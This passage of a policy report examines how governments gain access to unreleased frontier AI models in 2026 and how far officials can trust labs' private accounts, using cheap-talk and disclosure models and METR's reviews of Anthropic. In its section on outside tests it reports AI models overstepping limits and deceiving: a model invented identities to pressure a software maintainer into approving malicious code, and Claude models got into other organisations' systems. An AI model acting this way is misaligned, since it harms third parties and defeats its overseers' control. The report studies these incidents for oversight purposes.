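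On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had earlier reported that the company had "declined" to submit the model, which made withholding it look like Anthropic's own decision.

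Based on Politico's report, the White House is the more likely cause. Anthropic also said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners. But the date of the request isn't public, so Anthropic may have acted first.

The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September, but the US government also reviewed it and may have gone first. If so, OpenAI followed the policy without any visible harm to the British.

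On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, gives no reason for the change. The dispute had been public for a few weeks, and Britain's access depended throughout on a decision in Washington.

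A foreign government therefore gets informal access only if a lab is willing to share its model and the lab's home government doesn't object. In the spring, Anthropic wasn't willing to share its model with the EU, and by June the US government objected. Britain had skilled testers, good relations with the labs and close intelligence ties with the United States, but a request with no known legal force was apparently enough to interrupt its testing.

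Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Compulsory testing would stop a lab from refusing, but it would not remove the home government's power, because a British or European law can't release an American company from US export controls. At worst, the company would have to break one country's law or withdraw its model from the other.

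The request had a reasonable purpose, since any government would want to repair its own networks before more people could use a tool for attacking them. But when AISI can't test, the United States loses the chance to learn about problems that the larger British institute might find and CAISI might miss.

### Companies and the public

In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of companies that get early access to their cyber models. A White House official replied that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. If CNBC's sources were right, a hospital or power company that wanted one of these models had to satisfy officials as well as the lab, and couldn't read the criteria.

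A similar problem arose on 4 August, when White House staff presented the finished voluntary framework to companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries in the industry that companies not briefed on the framework would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. If they did, the government would get the least information about the developers it was already least familiar with.

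Some developers of open models were present. Meta and Nvidia both make such models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that an earlier White House briefing on the planned order had included the start-up Reflection AI. But Meta and Nvidia are large companies with many other interests in Washington, and they may not have raised the concerns of a small lab.

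Smaller labs fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Being left out of the reviews also spares these labs a delay of up to a month before each release, which could help them catch up. It is too early to say which effect is larger. Companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could volunteer one for review, and officials could have settled that by publishing a paragraph.

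The public knew even less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". In September, prominent organisations on the left and right jointly asked the administration to publish the framework. Representative Lori Trahan wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work outsiders can question. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access. Congress could do both by letting intelligence agencies test models while a civilian agency publishes the rules and is accountable for the results.

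### The security case for a short list

Anyone who can use a model like Mythos may misuse it or let someone else in. Lowenkron and Anderson report that, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos Preview, a few members of a private online forum got into the model without permission. Each new partner adds employees, passwords and contractors that an attacker can target.

Access is clearly harder to protect when more organisations have it. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). With 190, roughly the number after Anthropic's June expansion, it is about 85%. These figures are only illustrative, since the 1% is invented and the risks aren't really independent.

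The same arithmetic gives little reason to leave out CISA. Adding a forty-first organisation raises the chance of a leak from 33.1% to 33.8%. With access, the agency responsible for defending civilian networks could test the danger for itself and advise thousands of operators who would not need access themselves. The security argument against giving Mythos to each of those operators is much stronger.

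An official can tell agencies to speed up their repairs without giving them Mythos or describing a single unpatched flaw. Some of the technology chiefs were already working with companies on their own to get reports of flaws sooner and to automate more of the repair work, because they knew they couldn't wait for access.

### When the defenders are left out

For about two months, CISA knew that Mythos was dangerous but couldn't run it. It could pass on Anthropic's warnings, but it couldn't test them on the kinds of systems its audience uses. The NSA and CAISI may have shared their results with CISA. But the NSA's expertise is in intelligence and secret networks, and a small water company needs advice that suits its old control equipment and part-time technician.

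The harm done by the delay is unclear, and no public evidence shows that an attack succeeded because CISA lacked Mythos. One of Washington Technology's sources warned that the model was "not some magical silver bullet", since an agency still has to confirm each flaw and decide how to respond. CISA had fewer people to do that than it once did, so receiving Mythos in April might have given it more findings than its staff could handle.

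By June, Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use, and no European institution could see the findings. Glasswing's partners included large software suppliers such as Apple and Amazon, whose repairs also protect European customers, and this limited some of the harm. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already patching their systems successfully with less sophisticated models.

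But a supplier's patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it, and many European banks run old software that is hard to change. Their supervisors had to decide which repairs were urgent without seeing what Mythos had found. The supervisors could have used a list of the affected products ranked by urgency long before ENISA was ready to run the model.

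## How far officials can believe what a lab tells them in private

Officials who hear about a dangerous model have to decide how much of the lab's account to believe. The lab knows far more about the model than they do, and it may have reasons to overstate or understate the danger.

| What a lab may want | How it may shade the truth | A case where the motive was present |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Overstates a foreign threat | Altman's reported claim about China, 2017 |
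| Influence over policy | Overstates how soon powerful AI will arrive | Altman's phone call with Trump, January 2025 |
| Government contracts | Overstates what its models can do | Anthropic's talks about federal use of Mythos, April 2026 |
| A prompt release | Understates the danger | Altman's visit to Washington, July 2026 |
| Freedom from restrictions | Understates the danger | Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, June 2026 |
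| Protection from leaks | Leaves things out | Anthropic's cuts to an outside assessment, November 2026 |

These motives can distort a lab's account in different ways in the same meeting. A lab that wants both a contract and an early release has reason to exaggerate what its model can do and to understate how often it misbehaves. Officials therefore can't correct for this by discounting everything the lab says equally.

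### What talk alone can convey

A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare points out that if an employer asks job applicants how good they are, every applicant will claim to be good. Economists call such claims cheap talk. The sender gives up nothing by making them, the receiver can't check them, and the two have different interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information if those interests partly overlap.

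Suppose a model's danger, *d*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). Only the lab knows *d*. The official chooses a response, *y*, on the same scale and wants it to match the danger, so the official's loss is (*y* − *d*)². The lab wants a response higher than *d* by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because alarm brings funding, so its loss is (*y* − *d* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

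The official can't rely on an exact figure from this lab. If *d* is 0.40 and *b* is 0.05, the lab wants a response of 0.45 and will report 0.45 to an official who takes reports at face value. If the official learns to subtract 0.05, the lab will report 0.50. Rough categories work better, because a lab that wants to exaggerate has to jump a whole category, and the jump may bring a stronger response than even the lab wants. With *b* = 0.05, three categories are possible:

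| Message | True danger | Official's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A lab whose model has a danger level of 0.40 wants officials to choose a response of 0.45. Reporting "medium" leads to a response of 0.30, and reporting "high" leads to 0.73. The lab honestly reports "medium" because 0.30 is closer to what it wants.

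At the cut-off between two neighbouring messages, the lab is undecided about which to send, so the response it wants must lie exactly halfway between the official's responses to the two. The official answers each message with the midpoint of its range, so each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below. *N* ranges that widen by this amount fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. For *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the lab can use at most three messages.

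The official's uncertainty about the danger, measured as variance, is 0.083 before the lab speaks. The three messages reduce it to 0.016 on average. When *b* = 0.2, only two messages are possible, one for dangers below 0.10 and one for dangers above it, and the variance falls only to 0.061. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing, even though both sides still want a stronger response to a greater danger.

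When the lab exaggerates, its messages are vaguest at the dangerous end of the scale. With *b* = 0.05, "high" covers more than half the scale, so an official who hears it can't tell a moderate problem from a catastrophe.

The reverse happens if the lab wants a response 0.05 lower, for instance to avoid a delay: the cut-offs become 0.53 and 0.87. The official then learns a great deal from "high", which means a danger above 0.87, while "low" covers everything up to 0.53. So when a lab fears restrictions, an official should take its admission of danger seriously and give its reassurance little weight.

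The lab doesn't gain from its bias on average, because the official allows for it, but the lab does lose the ability to pass on precise information. In practice, officials don't know the size of the bias, *b*. If they guess too low, the lab can mislead them, and if they guess too high, they may ignore an accurate warning. They also meet the same few labs repeatedly, so a lab that exaggerates once may find them harder to convince later.

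Labs also risk punishment if they lie to officials, since a knowingly false statement to the US government about something important can be a crime. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) adds such a penalty to a model of communication between a sender and a receiver. The sender still exaggerates, and the receiver still can't tell the most extreme cases apart, but the receiver can learn more when the penalty is heavy. A prosecutor might be able to prove that a lab invented a test score, but would find it much harder to prove that a chief executive didn't believe his own forecast.

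### When silence counts against a lab

Officials can learn more from evidence that a lab can withhold but not falsify, such as the result of a test they could repeat. Kartik traces the theory of this "verifiable disclosure" to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose each lab has a reliable score for its model's danger, from 0 to 1, and wants to look safe. If an official assumes that a silent lab's model is average, at 0.5, every lab with a lower score gains by showing it. The labs that stay silent then have scores between 0.5 and 1, so the official raises the estimate for them to 0.75. Labs with scores below 0.75 now gain by showing theirs too. This continues until the official assumes that a silent lab has the worst possible score, and can treat a refusal to show the score almost as an admission that the model is highly dangerous.

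Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the official can't tell whether the lab has anything to report. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a lab has run the test. Labs then show scores below 0.67 and hide higher ones, which leaves half of all labs silent. Half of the silent labs never ran the test and have an average danger of 0.5, while the other half are hiding scores that average 0.83. The official's best estimate for any silent lab is therefore 0.67, so a lab hiding a score of 0.95 looks considerably safer than it is.

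Officials who deal with unreleased models often can't tell why a lab hasn't mentioned something. A lab that doesn't mention biological weapons may have found nothing, may not have looked, or may be hiding a bad result. A list of the tests the lab has run would help officials a lot, even without all the results. A lab can also have a decent reason to withhold something, such as a trade secret or an unpatched flaw, so it isn't always fair to assume the worst.

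### When a second informant helps

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the cheap-talk model in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) to an official who hears from two experts in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the official does just as well by listening only to the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and a further round in which they can rebut each other may bring out the whole truth.

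All the frontier labs gain if officials think that AI is vital to national security and that data centres need more electricity, so agreement among their chief executives on those points is weak evidence. The labs have more reason to disagree about whether one company's model is too dangerous to sell, but a rival may still hesitate to call for a restriction that could apply to its own next model. Amazon was an unusual informant because, as an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose money from its own warning.

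Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the truth. Labs often don't, so a second lab can catch an honest mistake even if it has the same bias as the first lab. When Anthropic and OpenAI separately told the government about weaknesses in cryptography, officials had less reason to fear that one research team had made an error.

### Altman's reported claim about China

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor summarised in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the New Yorker reported that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual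 task a person can.

According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, he made the claim repeatedly and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

The two summaries differ on how firmly Altman's claim was rejected. Futurism writes that this official thought Altman had made it all up, while Kanchwala reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. A secret project could exist without leaving evidence, and Altman might have believed a rumour. China did publish an ambitious national AI plan in July 2017, but that is very different from a secret programme to build AGI.

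In the cheap-talk model, the bias *b* was large, because Altman was asking for billions and his case became stronger the more frightening the Chinese project sounded. He was co-chair of a small American research organisation and had no obvious way of knowing China's secrets. The officials rightly asked how he knew, and someone checked with people better placed to find out. OpenAI is not known to have received the money.

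A rival American lab would have been a poor check on this claim, because it could have asked for the same funding on the same grounds.

### The January 2025 briefing

A few days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman spoke to him by phone for 25 minutes. The Japan Times (2025) reports that, according to three people familiar with the call, Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term. At the time, Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI plans and give him an advantage over his rival Elon Musk.

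Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 19 January that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on 30 January. Its sources expected a leading company, possibly OpenAI, to announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks, and said several OpenAI staff were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. Axios also warned that investors had reason to exaggerate small advances.

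The next day Altman tried to calm the public. "Twitter hype is out of control again," he wrote. He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the following month, and he told people to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

Altman chose a different emphasis for Trump than for the public, but his statements don't quite conflict. He told Trump that a historic achievement would happen during his term, and he told the public about the limits of what OpenAI had. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so AGI could arrive by then even though OpenAI didn't have it in January 2025. Altman had also written on his blog that month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, so his optimism was public.

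According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already announced the briefing when it published its economic plan for AI, so the event was less mysterious than the first reports suggested. *The AI Deep State?* (Kyrylenko, 2025), citing Axios, describes an off-the-record event near Capitol Hill where Altman talked about AI's economic potential and showed officials and policy experts an agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI planned to release the agent by the end of March.

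Officials could soon compare that demonstration with a product anyone could try. It is much harder to hold Altman to his forecast of AGI, because he could have been sincere and wrong, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. In January 2025, an official who wanted to use the forecast could have asked what OpenAI expected its models to do by that summer, and later compared the answer with what happened.

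### "Fear tactics" and Mythos

The official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in April 2026 was partly complaining about its motives, and that part of the charge is plausible. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon and needed friends elsewhere in government. It was also considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. One reason to raise the money was to pay for the computing power to offer Mythos more widely. An alarming account of Mythos could help Anthropic win over both officials and investors.

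The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claims about the model itself. One of the company's showcase examples was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which it said Mythos had found, exploited and documented without human help. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, then showed that eight much smaller models could detect the same flaw.

Fort's result weakens the suggestion that only Mythos could have found the flaw. But he ran his test after Anthropic had announced the flaw, so he knew there was something to find, and detecting a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. UK AISI's finding that Mythos was a step up over earlier models is better evidence, because the institute ran its own tests and wasn't selling a competing product. Later confirmation that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems supports that finding.

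Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play" but said the people panicking about its implications were right. Officials seem to have reached a similar view. At the height of the Pentagon dispute, a defence official told Axios that the government was still talking to Anthropic only because "these guys are that good".

Anthropic also kept Mythos off general sale, which was more persuasive than a warning because a company that gives up revenue over a danger probably believes the danger is real. But if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more users, as the White House believed and the company denied, it gave up less revenue than it appeared to.

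Even if the danger is real, Anthropic's remedy may not be the only sensible one. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to about 50 organisations. OpenAI's model was somewhat worse than Mythos at finding flaws. Officials who accepted everything Anthropic told them about hacking still had to choose between the two approaches, and each company had a commercial reason to recommend its own.

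### Outside tests and internal records

Government testers can observe a model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the lab's account. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account in which the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

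British officials knew about this behaviour because their own staff had observed it, and they could publish what they found without waiting for Anthropic to decide how serious it was. A lab that agrees in advance to let the government test a model also can't choose to reveal only the good results.

Officials depend on a lab's records to learn how many incidents it has already had, because testing a model doesn't reveal this. The lab itself may not know what is in those records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, but the search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment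 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, that found no others as serious.

An official who heard "three incidents" in July was given a wrong number in good faith. Having to assemble the evidence for METR helped Anthropic correct it before METR had reviewed anything.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In a letter to Congress, the company described them as mainly the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, recounted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By 31 August, Anthropic was publicly attributing the incidents to poor operational security and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

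Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he argued that Anthropic's record also included safety measures that had cost it a lot commercially, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse. That is a fair reason to trust the company's general intentions, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular letter is accurate. This letter leaned the way one would expect from a company worried about restrictions.

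### Staff who speak up

Employees know things about a lab that outside testers can't see, including which warnings its leaders have ignored. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Amodei, who both later left to found their own companies, were among the staff who compiled memos about Altman. Semafor reports that Farrow and Marantz describe the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members saw the memos, and an official weighing a private claim from Altman would want to see them too, while remembering that Amodei now runs a competitor.

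California's 2025 frontier-AI law, SB 53, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Even with this protection, an employee who speaks up may lose friends, promotion and a future in a small industry. Many will therefore wait until they are very sure, so their reports will be more credible but will arrive later.

Staff can reduce the personal risk by acting together. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The number of signatures shows that the worry was common among people who build the models, but the petition gave officials no facts about a particular system. The signatories also weren't clearly defying their employers, since Altman told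 reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition, and he had discussed such tools with the White House himself.

Officials can approach employees rather than wait for them to come forward. Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments hold structured interviews with staff at frontier labs. If interviewers ask people in different teams similar questions, they can check whether the answers conflict with the lab's official account or with each other. An employee who answers routine questions also stands out less than one who telephones a regulator.

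If one employee in ten knows about a problem, interviewing 15 employees at random gives a 79% chance of reaching at least one who knows (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If only one in a hundred knows, the chance is 14%. Interviewers therefore need to pick the people most likely to know, and they can't leave that choice to the company. They also need to make it safe to answer frankly, since most employees own shares and want to keep their jobs.

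A lab's own survey of its staff is a weaker check. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

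### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an outside check depends on its terms.

| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing | Risk from misaligned models probably low, but the evidence is weak |
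| 5 November 2026 | Staff, internal data and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence from the main assessment | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

In the risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had been off for 11 months in some 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both statements hurt the company, which makes them easier to believe. But the gap ended in April, and the public didn't learn of it until August. If officials heard about the filters during those 11 months, they may well have assumed that the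 filters covered everyone.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of that report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

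An official who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of this. METR agreed because the models were weak, a reason that stops applying as the models improve.

For the November assessment, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the staff had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

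METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its findings. This partly solves the problem Dye identified, because readers know that something has been left out. METR's pilot study of four labs earlier that year, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, carries a similar statement. In any private briefing, officials could likewise ask the lab to list the subjects on which it is holding something back.

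Officials could also ask for the unredacted version. Anthropic said its concern was competitors, and CAISI isn't one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the difference between versions can be important. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the company's own data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

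The public statement may have been true, but it was like one of the broad messages in the cheap-talk model. Readers could take "not yet" to mean 1.2 or 1.9, and the difference mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

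Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Some of METR's staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The concern resembles regulatory capture, though METR isn't a regulator.

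METR's published criticism counts against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. Gyges's point about METR's lack of authority is stronger. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could not make Anthropic continue. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. A government body with a legal right to the records could criticise redactions without that risk.

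Anthropic has since loosened some of its control. In October it began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement.

Some claims would be hard to check even with complete access. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that more people can argue about what it means.

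Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, which a reviewer can challenge one at a time. But many of the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which no one can test directly. An official who receives such a report in private will learn more by asking about the underlying facts, such as how many transcripts the company searched, which tests it skipped and who chose the employees it surveyed.

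## What is written down, and what survives a change of government

A new administration gets its predecessor's files but not what departing officials remember. If a lab's chief executive warned a cabinet secretary by phone and nobody made a note, the next secretary will learn of the warning only if the lab repeats it. By then the lab may have a new product to sell and less reason to mention it.

### What US law captures

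The Federal Records Act requires agencies such as the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the NSA to document their policies, decisions and essential transactions, and those records stay with the agency when a president leaves. The Presidential Records Act of 1978, as Congress wrote it, covers the president, the vice president and the staff who advise them. Their records go to the National Archives at the end of the term. The public can request them after five years, but the departing president can keep some categories closed for up to 12. A new president can get an older file needed for current business, but someone has to know it exists.

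Neither law requires minutes of every conversation. An official who sends a work message from a personal account must copy it to an official account within 20 days, but a phone call creates no message to copy.

Notes from the same meeting can be subject to different rules on when the public can request them. When Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent in April 2026, any notes Wiles took were presidential records, which the public can't request until January 2034. Any notes Bessent took for the Treasury were agency records, which a journalist could have requested the next day.

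Other US rules produce a partial public record of who talks to the government.

| Rule | What outsiders can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Agency records, on request | Secrets, confidential business information, internal advice, and the files of the president's closest staff |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Charters, notices and minutes of outside advisory groups | Meetings where executives give their own views or just exchange information |
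| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Quarterly spending, subjects, and agencies that lobbyists contacted | Officials' names, dates, what anyone said, and most chief executives |
| White House visitor logs | Who came, when, and whom they saw | Phone and video calls, and every visit if the president chooses not to publish |

The FOIA exemption that matters most for AI labs covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A capability briefing under a nondisclosure agreement meets both conditions almost automatically.

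The exemption has a sensible purpose, since labs would show officials much less if they expected their briefing slides to be published. But it protects what companies give the government, so it is less suited to the government's own rules for using that information.

Congress passed the advisory-committee law in 1972 to find out which outsiders were shaping policy. It rarely applies to AI executives, because officials mostly talk to them one at a time or in groups that make no joint recommendation. Vance's call with seven chief executives in April 2026 probably fell outside the law for that reason. Courts have also read the law narrowly. Environmental groups argued that energy executives had in effect been members of Vice President Dick Cheney's 2001 energy task force, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto.

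Lobbying reports show how much the labs spend. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. But the law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, and few chief executives do. Sam Altman's talk with Howard Lutnick about GPT-5.6 in June 2026 does not have to appear in any report. Most conversations with the testers at CAISI don't have to be reported either, because the law covers only contacts with senior and political officials.

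Each president decides whether to publish White House visitor logs. The Obama administration published millions of entries from 2009 onwards, Trump stopped the releases in 2017, Biden resumed them, and they stopped again when Trump returned. So historians will be able to look up which AI executives visited in 2023 much sooner than which ones visited in 2026, when the visits mattered more.

### Published meetings in Britain and the EU

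British departments publish a quarterly list of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, giving the month or date, the organisation and a few words on the purpose. The lists showed that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, dined with Altman in the spring of 2025, but did not indicate the proposal that the Guardian later reported. People with knowledge of the talks told the newspaper that the two men had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost that could have reached £2 billion.

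The lists also leave out most officials below the top of a department, including the UK AISI staff who talk to labs most often. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a lab's own policy staff don't have to register. Anyone who wants a total for OpenAI or Anthropic has to add up the entries in each department's separate files.

Since January 2025, managers at the European Commission, and not just commissioners and their closest advisers, may meet only lobbyists who have joined the EU's transparency register. They must also disclose these meetings and publish minutes of them. Publishing meetings makes it possible to count them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with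 civil society groups and one with researchers.

That count covers the whole industry, and the frontier labs' share was small, but it still shows access more clearly than anything available in Washington. It doesn't record what officials learned, and technical staff without a management post can meet a lab without publishing anything. Some of the Commission's meetings with Anthropic about Mythos may have been of this kind.

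### A framework that companies could not copy

The US voluntary framework of August 2026 is a written procedure, but the companies meant to follow it don't have the final text. Axios reports that they received an earlier draft and returned it with their changes marked. They can presumably compare that draft with what they remember of the final version from the August meeting, but they can't prove which of their changes the White House accepted.

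If a lab remembers that the 30-day review starts when testers first log in, and a new official insists that it starts when the lab has supplied all its documents, the lab can object, but only the official can check the file. The next administration will have the same advantage. It could quietly revise the text, and a company that had planned a launch around the old version would have no copy to show what it said.

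Trump's order classified the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold for coverage, but it "does not similarly designate" the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order doesn't require the framework to be published, and a White House official said the administration wouldn't share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified.

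There are some good reasons not to publish the procedure. Officials may want to revise it after a few trials, and a published version can become difficult to change before anyone knows whether it works. Spies would also want details of how the government stores unreleased models. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported.

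The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the text of the AI evaluation framework, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, said she expected to agree a timetable for further releases very soon.

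The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The legal argument could depend on whether the framework is a finished policy. FOIA lets agencies withhold advice that officials exchange before a decision, but courts generally don't let them use that exemption for rules they have already adopted. The government could answer that a voluntary procedure isn't a rule in that sense.

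Whatever the courts decide, the suit has shown one advantage of written records. Nobody could have sued for the contents of a phone call.

### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

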